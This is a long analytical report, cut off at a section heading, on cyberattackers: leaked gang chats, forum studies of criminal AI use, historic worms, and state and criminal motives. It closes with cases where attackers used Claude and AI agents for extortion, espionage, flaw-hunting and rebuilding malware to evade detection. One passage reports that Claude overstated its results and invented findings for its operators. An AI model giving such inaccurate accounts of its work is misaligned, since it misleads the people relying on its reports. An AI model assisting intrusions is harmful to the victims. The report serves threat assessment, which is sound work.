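Prosecutors can seize computers and bank records, so court files can reveal roles, motives and spending that outsiders rarely see. But an indictment gives only the prosecution's case, and the accused may never stand trial. *Social Engineering Attacks* (2026), a review of research on attacks that work by deceiving people, describes how the criminologist Rutger Leukfeldt drew on investigations into 58 criminal networks. Leukfeldt separated specialists, which exist to carry out cyberattacks, from versatile groups, which turn to them when an opportunity arises. The review also links the proceeds of phishing, malware and identity theft to spending on luxuries. That spending is good evidence that greed motivates the criminals investigators find, but those criminals may be more careless than the rest.

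Leaks show how a group works day to day. In early 2022, an apparent insider published the internal chats of Conti, then one of the largest ransomware groups, after Conti made public statements about the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Studies of the chats found a hierarchy with defined leaders and specialised jobs, much like a legitimate business. Later, *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (Cornell, Roughan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a single description could represent the group over the whole twenty months. It used 168,740 messages between 450 user IDs, with a gap of about ten weeks in the winter of 2020–21.

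They divided the record into 14-day windows and measured how similar the pattern of who wrote to whom was in each pair of windows. The average correlation was only 0.211. They identified four periods in the group's history. The average was 0.428 for windows in the same period but 0.085 for windows from different periods, so an organisation chart from one period would have been a poor guide to the next. One of the biggest changes followed a move to a new chat platform.

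Cornell and colleagues also looked at how long an observer would take to find each participant. The busiest appeared quickly, while new, less active ones kept appearing throughout each period. An observer with a few weeks of intercepted messages might therefore identify the main players but badly underestimate the number of people around them.

The full count of 450 may overstate the number of people, because one person may have used several IDs. It is also not comparable with the ten people in RAND's OC3, because those ten all work on one operation, while the Conti chats include everyone who used the server.

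The LockBit leak suggests that not everyone in a famous gang is an expert. Of the 75 accounts on its panel, 62 were labelled "newbie" and only five "verified". Castaño and colleagues found that some users had chosen passwords as weak as "Lockbit123", which the panel stored unencrypted. But a "newbie" may have been new to LockBit rather than to hacking. The gang had opened a lower tier of membership to anyone who paid $777, and the panel contains little information about how well members could break into a network.

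Analysts can also read the same leak in different ways. SecurityWeek compared several accounts of leaked chats from Black Basta, another ransomware gang. Three suggested a well-run professional business, while the security firm Prodaft described a gang struggling with internal conflict. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they lead to different estimates of how long the group could sustain a difficult operation.

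### Have ordinary cybercriminals taken up AI?

Underground forums are the best public source of information about attackers, because their members discuss which tools they use and complain about the ones that don't work. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched an archive of more than 100 million posts for AI-related terms and found 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these closely, choosing some at random, some by topic and some with the help of a language model. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

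They found that beginners gained little from AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. People who could already program used chatbots much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets, mostly for generic coding. The forums contained no credible account of a model finding a new software flaw. Interest in "dark AI", chatbots advertised for crime, far exceeded any reported success, and the apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". AI was more useful for high-volume, low-profit schemes such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

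Hughes and colleagues then took a second sample that ran to July 2026. By then, forum members had adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers had, but beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results from AI tools without expertise. The researchers concluded that AI had not majorly disrupted the hacking side of this underground economy.

Anyone can join these forums, so the study misses invitation-only groups and larger criminal organisations. People who have found a profitable use for AI may also prefer not to advertise it. Hughes and colleagues reply that forum members make money by selling tools and gain status by showing off, so a method that worked would soon have led to products and tutorials, and they found very few. This is a good argument about ordinary criminals, but it is much weaker for a closed gang or a state, which has no reason to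 sell its methods. The second sample also ends five months before AISI's result on Zero Energy, long enough for forum members' experiences to change.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked for mentions of AI in discussions of fraud on Dread, one of the largest English-language dark web forums. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds, and searched for 32 expressions such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

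Only 1,102 posts and comments matched, 0.30% of the total. The hacking community accounted for 62% of them, while the communities for bank fraud and money laundering produced eight between them. But mentions rose from 1.4 to 29.1 a month after ChatGPT's release. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with a share of 1.04% even in the hacking community. Their method counts people who merely repeat the news and misses anyone who uses a model without naming it.

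On Dread, talk about AI clustered among hackers, whereas Hughes and colleagues found that in practice it was mainly used for fraud and money-making schemes. The simplest explanation is that people discuss a new tool in one place and use it in another. Victims' reports suggest more AI-enabled fraud than the discussions on Dread do. Sundriyal and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI about such fraud in 2025, with losses of over $893 million. But victims may blame AI for a fraud that didn't involve it, or fail to recognise one that did.

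Forum samples also give the most weight to people who post often. On Dread, 8.8% of accounts wrote 48.4% of the content, and most of the others appeared only briefly. The two studies support a profile of the ordinary criminal in mid-2026 as someone who uses AI for routine work, much as an office worker might. They provide little evidence that novices are becoming capable hackers.

### What nobody has counted

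To estimate harm, a developer needs to know how many attackers of each type exist, how many attacks each one attempts in a year, and how often those attempts succeed. Murray and colleagues looked for these numbers when they built their risk models, in a project led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI. They found little on the number of attackers or attempts, because attackers don't publish their staffing or how many campaigns they run. They also rarely found success rates for each step of an attack broken down by type of attacker and defender.

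These gaps matter because very different numbers of attackers and attempts can produce the same record of successful attacks. Suppose investigators know of 100 successful attacks in a year. They could come from ten groups that each make 20 attempts and succeed half the time, or from 100 groups that each make 100 attempts and succeed 1% of the time. If an AI model made every attempt succeed, the number of successful attacks would double in the first case and rise a hundredfold in the second.

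Attackers reveal little about their operations, and what they reveal is mostly about their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and they can report only the attacks they notice. Attackers' claims about their victims are not a reliable substitute. The Center for Internet Security contributed to Verizon's report, and the speakers in *Episode 188* of its podcast recommend treating such claims with "a healthy dose of distrust".

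Attribution adds another source of error. One victim in the LockBit chats was puzzled to be negotiating with LockBit, because the attack had come from RansomHub, a different gang. The affiliate behind the attack had switched gangs and taken the victim's data along. Anyone counting attackers by gang name could easily count that affiliate twice.

Murray and colleagues also found that sources gave very different values for the same statistic, often because a figure was ambiguous or rested on unstated assumptions. Data more than a year old may no longer apply, but recent data were so sparse that the researchers often had to combine several years. They put ranges around their estimates and had a cybersecurity expert review each baseline model, and they usually accepted the expert's corrections. Such reviews can catch implausible numbers, but they fill some of the gaps in the data with opinion.

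Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. Respondents broadly agreed on the scale of the risk but disagreed substantially about how willing states would be to release a destructive worm and how capable mid-level attackers were. Halstead and Righetti describe the underlying evidence as "fragmentary".

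### What governments and AI companies can see

Intelligence agencies can intercept attackers' communications, which makes government threat assessments one of the few sources on what foreign states intend. The public versions usually omit the evidence behind their judgements. Police statistics are more open but tend to describe the victims. *Cybercrime Victimization Among Young Adult Males Aged 18–20* (2026), for example, uses FBI figures to show that complaints from people in their twenties rose from 57,978 in 2022 to 71,399 in 2024. Such figures don't help estimate the attackers' skills or budgets.

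An AI company's records of banned accounts can include unsuccessful attacks, which breach statistics leave out. But the company seldom sees what the user did next, so it may not know whether the model's help made any difference.

Google has an unusual advantage because it both develops AI models and investigates cyberattacks. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, and a large collection of incidents catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group. They distilled these into seven typical attack chains, looked for the stages that took human attackers the most time, effort and expertise, and built 50 test challenges. Their work suggested that existing tests did too little to measure how AI might help attackers avoid detection and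 remain inside a network.

Murray and colleagues suggest that future risk models could use privileged data of this kind. But outsiders don't have the records, so they can't check what Google counted as an attempt, whether it identified the attackers correctly, or whether another analyst would have chosen the same seven chains. Rodriguez and colleagues relied partly on Google's analysis of known, persistent, usually state-linked hacking groups to judge which kinds of attack were likely, so their choices may reflect spies better than ordinary criminals.

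Companies have good reasons to withhold such records, which may contain private conversations and could show attackers how to avoid detection. Companies may also have reasons to present the records selectively. Hughes and colleagues point out that security firms benefit from making small experiments look like a major trend. They add that security firms and AI companies generally don't release the data behind their reports. An AI developer might also prefer its models to look hard to misuse. An independent auditor with access to the records could check how a company counts and classifies attackers without publishing anyone's conversations.

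## Who wants to launch large-scale attacks, and what holds them back?

Breach reports and leaked chats show what attackers have done. To estimate what they would do with better tools, a developer also needs to know what they want and fear. In their study of worms that destroy or lock data, Halstead and Righetti distinguish between harm the attacker intends, side effects the attacker foresees and accepts, and accidents. The people behind the most costly attacks on record had no particular grievance against many of their victims, so an attacker's aim is a poor predictor of how much harm an attack will do.

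### Individuals and the early worms

Worms provide the longest record of who has been willing to cause large-scale damage. Halstead and Righetti use a dataset compiled by Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent. It covers events since 1998 that hit many companies and cost more than $800 million, according to at least one public source. Seventeen of these events were worms, of which thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, two in 2007–2008, and two in 2017.

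ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000, infected about 50 million computers. It corrupted documents and sent passwords to its author, who apparently wanted to prove their skill as a hacker. By one estimate, it took two person-weeks of work. Sasser took about two person-months and infected between 500,000 and a million machines in 2004. The authorities suspected that its author was also showing off.

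Halstead and Righetti conclude that individuals regularly released worms of this kind until about 2005, infecting from thousands to tens of millions of systems, but the evidence about who was responsible is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Of the thirteen worms from 1999 to 2004, they attribute three to individuals with confidence (Melissa, ILOVEYOU and Sasser), five to individuals tentatively, and one to an organised group, leaving four unattributed. They also couldn't establish a motive for about 30% of the seventeen worms, and they assume that the worms' creators wanted destruction or recognition, since there was no obvious way to make money.

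Most of these authors also didn't try to destroy data. Of the early worms, only ILOVEYOU and SirCam were designed to do so, and a bug disabled at least part of SirCam's destructive code. The others mainly clogged networks with traffic, knocked websites offline or switched off security software. Their authors were willing to disrupt strangers' computers, but that doesn't mean they would have wiped them.

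The worms became rarer as defences improved. Email filters began to catch most unwanted messages, and Microsoft introduced regular security updates in 2003, explicitly in response to worms. After it changed the default settings in Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Malicious software also took more work to write. The average in one sample rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. Halstead and Righetti infer that amateurs stopped releasing major worms because they no longer could.

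The early damage figures are much less reliable than the counts of infected machines. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) expands the dataset to 24 events, 14 of them from 1998 to 2004. It puts the cost of the 2003 SoBig worm at $37 billion, while estimates presented at a congressional hearing that year ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Many of the largest figures come from Mi2g, a security firm that kept its method secret. Mi2g's reliability matters a great deal because about 93% of the losses in an earlier version of the dataset fell between 1998 and 2008, according to The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*.

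Johansmeyer finds Mi2g credible partly because other experts criticised it, but criticism is not normally a reason to trust a source. Halstead and Righetti suspect that the early figures are at least ten times too high. Mi2g's data imply that the cost of major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey that the FBI helped run shows a 1.6-fold rise. Johansmeyer's list also includes the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which resulted from a faulty software update, not an attack.

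### The leak of 2017

A leak in 2017 was close to a natural experiment. By 2012 at the latest, the US National Security Agency had developed unusually powerful exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), which it used for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole a collection of the agency's tools, including these exploits, and published the exploits on 14 April 2017. North Korea's WannaCry worm, which struck on 12 May, and Russia's NotPetya worm, which struck on 27 June, both used them. Halstead and Righetti know of no other major worm since 2009.

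WannaCry locked the files on about 230,000 machines within hours and demanded payment, apparently to raise money for North Korea. But because of errors in the code and the payment system, it collected only about $250,000, and it's unclear whether North Korea ever cashed the money. Seven hours into the attack, a security researcher activated an off switch that the worm's creators had left in the code, which prevented most of the further damage.

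NotPetya was an act of sabotage against Ukraine, which was at war with Russia. The attackers got in through accounting software that 80% of Ukrainian firms used. The worm displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no way to recover their data, so the demand was probably a disguise. A Ukrainian official said the worm disabled about 10% of the country's computers and that half of those were beyond repair. It also reached foreign companies with offices in Ukraine, such as the shipping company Maersk, and many companies in Russia. The damage could have been worse, but the attackers tried to confine it to Ukraine, and many organisations had already installed a fix that Microsoft released in March.

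The leak shows little about whether better tools create new motives, because it helped two governments that were already preparing attacks. Russian hackers began work on NotPetya in December 2016 and may have had the exploits by February 2017. By then, North Korea had an early version of WannaCry.

Halstead and Righetti offer two explanations for the timing. Either the two states couldn't develop such exploits themselves, or they had some and were saving them for espionage. They think Russia probably could develop them and North Korea probably couldn't. If they are right, the leak gave North Korea a capability it lacked, while it mainly let Russia use a powerful exploit without giving up a valuable secret. A frontier model that found powerful exploits cheaply might have either effect, depending on the state.

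### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

Halstead and Righetti put the damage at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Behind these round numbers are four calculations.

| Worm | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | Reported losses of eight companies ($1.8 billion) plus estimated losses of their customers ($7.3 billion) | $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars | Leaves out Ukrainian companies and all governments, and ignores sales that rivals gained |
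| NotPetya | Ukraine's loss, put at 0.5% of GDP by its finance minister, scaled to other countries by income | $2.6 billion | Nobody can verify the minister's figure |
| WannaCry | NotPetya's cost per infected machine, multiplied by WannaCry's infections | $4 billion at most | WannaCry did less damage to each machine |
| WannaCry | Losses at English hospitals (£6 million), scaled up to the whole health service and then the world | About $1 billion | Several highly subjective assumptions |

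The first calculation comes from a study by Crosignani and colleagues, the only academic study Halstead and Righetti found that explains how it estimated NotPetya's cost. The total is too low in one respect because it leaves out Ukraine, where about 75% of infections occurred. It is too high in another because some of the "lost" sales went to competitors or took place a few months later. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called the local figures "rather arbitrary".

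A former White House adviser also estimated NotPetya's cost at $10 billion but published no calculations. Johansmeyer adopts that number and dismisses a RAND range of $3 billion to $57 billion as extreme. The estimates of $9.1 billion and $10 billion roughly agree, which makes it plausible that the cost was in the billions but doesn't justify a more precise figure. Dollar totals also understate the harm to Ukrainians, for whom losing a given amount of money is a greater hardship than for people in richer countries.

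Even on the lower estimate, WannaCry caused about $4,000 of damage for every dollar it collected. A developer that judged financially motivated attackers by their potential earnings would miss almost all of the harm from such an attack.

### States: espionage, sabotage and revenue

A state that spies usually has good reason to avoid visible damage. In the SolarWinds operation, which the US attributes to Russia, hackers tampered with updates to widely used network software and read emails at several US government departments. *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, a fellowship project from 2023, guesses that about 200 people each worked the equivalent of eight full weeks, or 64,000 hours in total. Technology executives told the Senate that at least 1,000 engineers took part, but their companies were among the victims, which gave them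 an incentive to make the attackers sound formidable. Victims installed the tampered software in the spring of 2020 and nobody discovered it until December, whereas wiping the victims' computers would have ended the operation at once.

Halstead and Righetti give several reasons states rarely use destructive worms. Governments tolerate espionage in practice but may retaliate for destruction. A worm can spread to the state that released it or to that state's allies, as NotPetya did. Releasing one exposes exploits and occupies staff who could otherwise be spying. Ordinary weapons are also often better at destroying things. Russia doesn't appear to have released another worm since NotPetya, even during its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

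Johansmeyer, in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, also argues that fear of runaway damage has produced "considerable restraint", and estimates that widespread state attacks cost $40 billion over 26 years. That total matches the sum of three entries in *Rewriting History*: $21.7 billion for the Yaha worm, $13 billion for NotPetya and $5.2 billion for WannaCry, all in 2025 dollars. More than half of the total therefore seems to come from Yaha. Halstead and Righetti attribute that worm to a group of Indian hackers, not to the Indian state, and the estimate of its cost comes from a single source.

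Russia has shown restraint about worms, but not about sabotage in general. *Russian hackers teamed up to wipe data at Ukrainian grain firm* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an attack that began in July 2025, when a Russian-aligned espionage group got into a Ukrainian grain firm's network. Researchers at the security company ESET believe the group then handed its access to Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, which wiped the firm's data in September. Attacking a single chosen target carried far less risk of hitting Russian companies than releasing a worm would have.

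Espionage and sabotage are also getting harder to tell apart by their tools. In July 2026, Microsoft warned of malware that can both spy quietly and wipe data (Poireault, 2026, *New ‘GigaWiper’ Malware Combines Espionage & Destructive Capabilities*). A threat profile that lists "spy" as a fixed type may therefore understate the harm, because a state that breaks in to spy can later switch to sabotage.

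North Korea is the main example of a state that attacks for revenue. Most governments can raise money through taxes, but North Korea is under heavy sanctions and has relatively little to lose diplomatically. It also has few internet-connected systems that a worm could hit, although its ally China has many. It has made the most money from targeted theft, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. The WannaCry worm made only $250,000, so money alone gives North Korea little reason to try another worm.

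### Organised criminals

In 2008 a Ukrainian criminal group released Conficker, a worm that gave them control of about ten million computers. Halstead and Righetti classify the motive as financial. The group evidently had enough skill to do great harm, but the worm spread further than intended and attracted so much attention that it became "too hot to use". The group never launched a major attack with it.

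Attention can even endanger gangs that have a safe haven. Russia seldom prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested suspects after the DarkSide gang's 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident. Another gang, BlackMatter, avoided certain sectors so it wouldn't provoke a similar response. A gang using a worm would struggle to choose its targets this way, and the worm might infect computers in the country that shelters the gang.

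Worms are also a clumsy way to collect ransoms. The attacker needs victims who can pay and who believe that payment will restore their data. Somebody also has to negotiate with them, which is easier with a few large companies than with 100,000 small ones. This restraint depends on the cost of labour, so it would weaken if an AI model could handle thousands of negotiations at once. Attackers would still fear arrest, and that fear might grow if the larger number of victims drew more police attention.

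Criminals can reach many organisations without a worm. In 2023 the Clop gang stole data from users of MOVEit, a program for transferring files. Public estimates of the cost run as high as $15.8 billion, but Johansmeyer uses $1 billion. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* attributes that figure to private conversations with insurance executives, who described the loss as relatively contained. Clop's aim helps explain the limited loss, because a gang that threatens to publish stolen data doesn't need to stop its victims from working.

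### Political groups and state proxies

The Indian Snakes designed the Yaha worm to knock Pakistani websites offline, as revenge on Pakistani hackers who had defaced Indian ones. The worm spread only when people clicked on infected links, which limited its reach. Many later groups have had the same motive, but some now have government support.

In March 2026 Handala, a group backed by Iran, claimed to have wiped more than 200,000 systems at Stryker, an American maker of medical technology. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that the group called this retaliation for a February missile strike on a school in Iran that killed at least 175 people, mostly children. Handala also claimed to have taken 50 terabytes of data and shut Stryker's offices in 79 countries, according to AFP's *Iran hacking group claims attack on US medical company* (2026). The figures for the damage come from the attackers,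 who had good reason to exaggerate. However, the attack was aimed at a particular company, unlike a worm that spreads at random.

Publicity is one of the aims of a group like Handala, though it endangers spies and extortionists. Foreign prosecutors are unlikely to reach hackers whose own government protects them, so sanctions are one of the few ways to punish them. The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026) reported in August that the US Treasury had sanctioned hackers linked to Iran's intelligence ministry over breaches of American infrastructure.

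By December, Iran-linked hackers were again attacking water and energy utilities. Researchers believed the group had expanded its capabilities and become a larger concern (Geller, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, 2026). The campaign covered the US and the UK and had expanded from one manufacturer's industrial control systems to several (The Hacker News, *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign...*, 2026). These hackers may not be the people the Treasury sanctioned, but the sanctions evidently didn't deter everyone who hacks on Iran's behalf.

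### Young hackers, and a doubtful claim of responsibility

Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young, English-speaking hackers, extorted the British retailers M&S and Co-op in 2025. Such hackers often get in by impersonating staff on the phone, which takes confidence and fluent English more than technical skill. M&S expected the attack to cost it about £300 million in profit. Co-op limited the damage by shutting down parts of its own network. In July, police arrested four people aged 17 to 20. Money is clearly part of the motive, but these groups also boast in public, much as early worm writers did.

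Their boasts can mislead investigators. Later in 2025, an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A related group, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, claimed responsibility, but later reporting undermined that claim. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) says that in June 2026 the *New York Times* cited people close to the investigation who linked Russian hackers to the attack, although the newspaper didn't explicitly blame the Russian government. The newspaper also reported that a Jordanian hacker known as "Rey" had separately broken into part of the company's network.

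Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, suspects that Russia at least tacitly approved the attack. Kaiser points to the apparent lack of a ransom demand, the unfamiliar ransomware and the timing, just before the launch of a new vehicle. On this view, the attackers posed as criminals to create doubt and so avoid retaliation. If states can escape the consequences this way, fear of retaliation restrains them less than the record of worms suggests.

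The missing ransom demand is weaker evidence of sabotage than it seems. Ashish Shrestha, then the carmaker's head of information security, told Muncaster's publication that the attackers asked within 24 hours for the police to be kept out, and that the company never contacted the attackers. A gang that expected its victim to open negotiations could have behaved the same way. Sabotage is plausible but unproven, and an analyst who classifies the attack as "state" or "criminal" today may have to reclassify it later.

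### Insiders

None of the worms that Halstead and Righetti examine is known to have been an insider attack. A smaller, well-documented insider attack took place in Maroochy Shire, Australia, in 2000. Vitek Boden had worked for the firm that installed the controls of a sewage system there. After failing to get a job with the local council, he used his knowledge of the system and some of the firm's equipment to release hundreds of thousands of litres of raw sewage. He acted out of a grudge, and the damage was confined to one district because he knew and could reach only one system.

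Insiders' access makes them dangerous to their own organisation, but it usually doesn't extend to thousands of others. Insiders are also easier to identify than strangers, because few people share their knowledge and grievance. An AI model could supply technical skills that a disgruntled employee lacks, but a large-scale attack would still require either an employer that many organisations depend on, such as a software supplier, or a way to spread the damage.

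### Would more people attack if it took less skill?

Halstead and Righetti argue that many more people would release destructive worms if they could. Their best evidence is the early worms, which several people released with little to gain when two weeks' work was enough to infect millions of computers. Such attacks became rare once they grew harder. The argument holds even if most hackers aren't reckless, because if a million people gained the ability and one in 100,000 wanted to use it, there would be ten attackers. For this reason, the experts and forecasters in their survey thought it very likely that at least one hobbyist would be willing to attack.

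But incentives have changed since 2000. Prosecutors in the Philippines dropped the case against ILOVEYOU's suspected author because no law there covered the act. Today, the author of a worm on that scale could expect an international manhunt. A talented teenager can also now make money from hacking, legally by reporting flaws to companies or illegally through ransomware, and so has a reason not to waste a valuable exploit on a prank. Some of the early authors may also not have foreseen how far their worms would spread. Melissa's author claimed that the damage was accidental, though he was facing prison and had a reason to say so.

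A further objection is that capable attackers have shown restraint. The leading states could probably have released a worm designed to harm the whole world at any time since 1998, and Halstead and Righetti found no case in which one did. Some criminal groups also had the skill until at least 2008 and didn't use it for mass destruction. But these states and groups have income, territory or staff to protect. People who spend years learning to hack may also gain a salary and a reputation that they could lose. If a model supplied the skill in an afternoon, it would reach people who hadn't spent those years learning. Halstead and Righetti know of no terrorist group that has released a major destructive worm, but they are unsure whether any had the means, so the absence of such attacks is weak evidence about whether terrorists would be willing to launch one.

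The 2017 leak partly tests how many people are willing to launch large-scale attacks, because anyone could download the exploits. The only actors to use them in major worms were two states, although hobbyists and criminals far outnumbered governments. It may be that fewer people are willing to launch such attacks than the early worms imply, or that the rest of the work was still too difficult. Halstead and Righetti estimate that an attack would have been effective for only about three months, before enough organisations had installed the fix, and they think it unlikely that an individual could have finished the work even in a year. Because the leak removed only the hardest step, it doesn't show what hobbyists would do with a model that helped them with every step.

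## What have attackers done with AI models so far?

Most public evidence about attackers' use of AI comes from Anthropic and Google, and both companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. They show what some attackers have managed to do with a model, but not how many others tried or how often they failed.

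Seven cases have enough public detail to compare. Some attackers had accounts with an AI company, while others used stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense.

| Attacker | Aim | Prior skill | Access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone extortionist (2025) | Ransoms | Had working methods of their own | Claude accounts |
| GTG-1002 (2025) | Espionage | Professional and well resourced | Claude accounts |
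| Russian espionage group | Military and diplomatic secrets | Probably experienced state hackers | Claude, by an undisclosed route |
| Chinese-speaking group in Changsha | Espionage and unknown software flaws | Included two computing undergraduates | Claude accounts |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Ransoms and sale of stolen data | Mixed | Claude accounts and stolen keys |
| Lone French-speaking activist | Exposing political opponents | Unclear | Stolen keys |
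| Russian-speaking operators (Google's November case) | Unclear | Unclear | Keys for several companies' models, plus models run locally |

### The extortionist of 2025

In mid-2025 one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run software, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude helped at nearly every stage. It looked for vulnerable systems, collected passwords, moved through networks and decided which data to take. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands usually ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 but were occasionally higher. Anthropic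 banned the accounts but doesn't report whether anyone paid.

Anthropic describes a "sophisticated cybercriminal operation", and the criminal gave Claude a written guide to their preferred methods, which suggests they were not a novice. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes an interview in which Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a sophisticated attacker could now do alone what might once have taken a team of them. In NIST's terms, that is automation. To count the case as accessibility, an analyst would need evidence that this person couldn't have hacked anyone without AI.

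The same report has better evidence of AI making up for missing skill, though in ordinary office work. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at technology companies, to earn money for the country's weapons programmes. Anthropic found that they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without Claude. A fraudulent employee also has an insider's access, which a state could later use to do more harm.

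### GTG-1002 and the 80 to 90% figure

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for attackers who misuse AI). MITRE, which has added the campaign to its catalogue, says more cautiously that the group is probably linked to China.

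Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how people chose the targets and the group's own software then divided the work among several copies of Claude. The copies mapped the victims' networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected credentials, moved laterally and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The operators stepped in to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take. Afterwards they apparently handed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions among the 30 or so targets, so most may have escaped.

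Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, pace and pattern of the requests, which arrived at several per second at peak times. Nobody can type that fast, so the pace is good evidence that the software was running largely by itself. But calculating a percentage also requires deciding what to count, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it decided.

Two of its examples suggest that the figure isn't simply a share of working time. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spends five to twenty minutes. If the shortest times go together and so do the longest, people did about 3 to 5% of the work in these examples, well below Anthropic's overall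 figure of 10 to 20%. The difference might be time spent choosing targets and planning. Counting major decisions instead would give people a far larger share, because they decided whom to attack and when to go further.

Some outsiders doubted the figure altogether. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* names Dan Tentler, whose views Ars Technica had reported, as one of them. Anthropic published no logs or worked calculation to settle the matter, and its own finding that Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes made them up supports their doubts. Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its claims, and some of the 80 to 90% must have been wasted effort.

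Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the autonomy of its cases in words, without a similar percentage. For GTG-1002, the exact number matters less than how the group organised the work. Anthropic has since said that the group used about as many techniques as a medium-risk user and stood out because an AI agent coordinated them.

### Spies and students

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most experienced attackers it describes are probably a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, whose methods and targets resemble those of Russian state spies. Anthropic says this resemblance is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

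The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. It used one of its platforms to take email from at least eight organisations, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, and broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests with connections to Ukraine. Microsoft had published its own report on the hotel Wi-Fi part of the operation in July.

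The group used AI at every stage, but the most revealing use came after the break-ins. Spies lose time and money whenever a security product starts detecting their tools. This group had AI agents watch for such detections and rebuild the affected tools until the products no longer flagged them. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers could, "at least in theory", now get round new detections faster than defenders can develop them. That caveat is sensible, because defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour, which is harder to disguise than a file. Still, the case supports Rodriguez and colleagues' concern that AI models are tested too little on avoiding detection and staying inside a network.

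The operators chose each target themselves and otherwise stepped in mostly to improve the automated workflows. Some routine jobs, such as renewing stolen access, ran on a schedule without them.

Another espionage operation, GTG-10007, is harder to place in a profile. Its Chinese-speaking members probably live in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates studying computing and communications. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying to another for a job in offensive hacking. The group targeted about 50 organisations around the world. It took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Thirteen AI agents also collected public military and government documents on a schedule, with no person involved.

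Anthropic says this collection matched the priorities of state intelligence but doesn't name a sponsor. It also reports that the automated workflows searched for targets in many countries, while the operators' hands-on work focused only on victims inside China. That pattern is odd for foreign spies. The members might have been contractors, trainees or ambitious amateurs, and a developer would estimate very different levels of funding and persistence for each.

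The group's most worrying work was its search for unknown software flaws. It set up AI workflows that kept examining software and trying to write exploits while the operators were away. One workflow, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Some of these may not be real, since models can report false discoveries, as they did for GTG-1002. The group also confirmed, in its own laboratory, several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. People who discover such flaws normally rank near the top of the STIX sophistication scale. These students weren't novices, but few undergraduates could have kept up such a broad research programme without AI.

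### Data thieves and a lone activist

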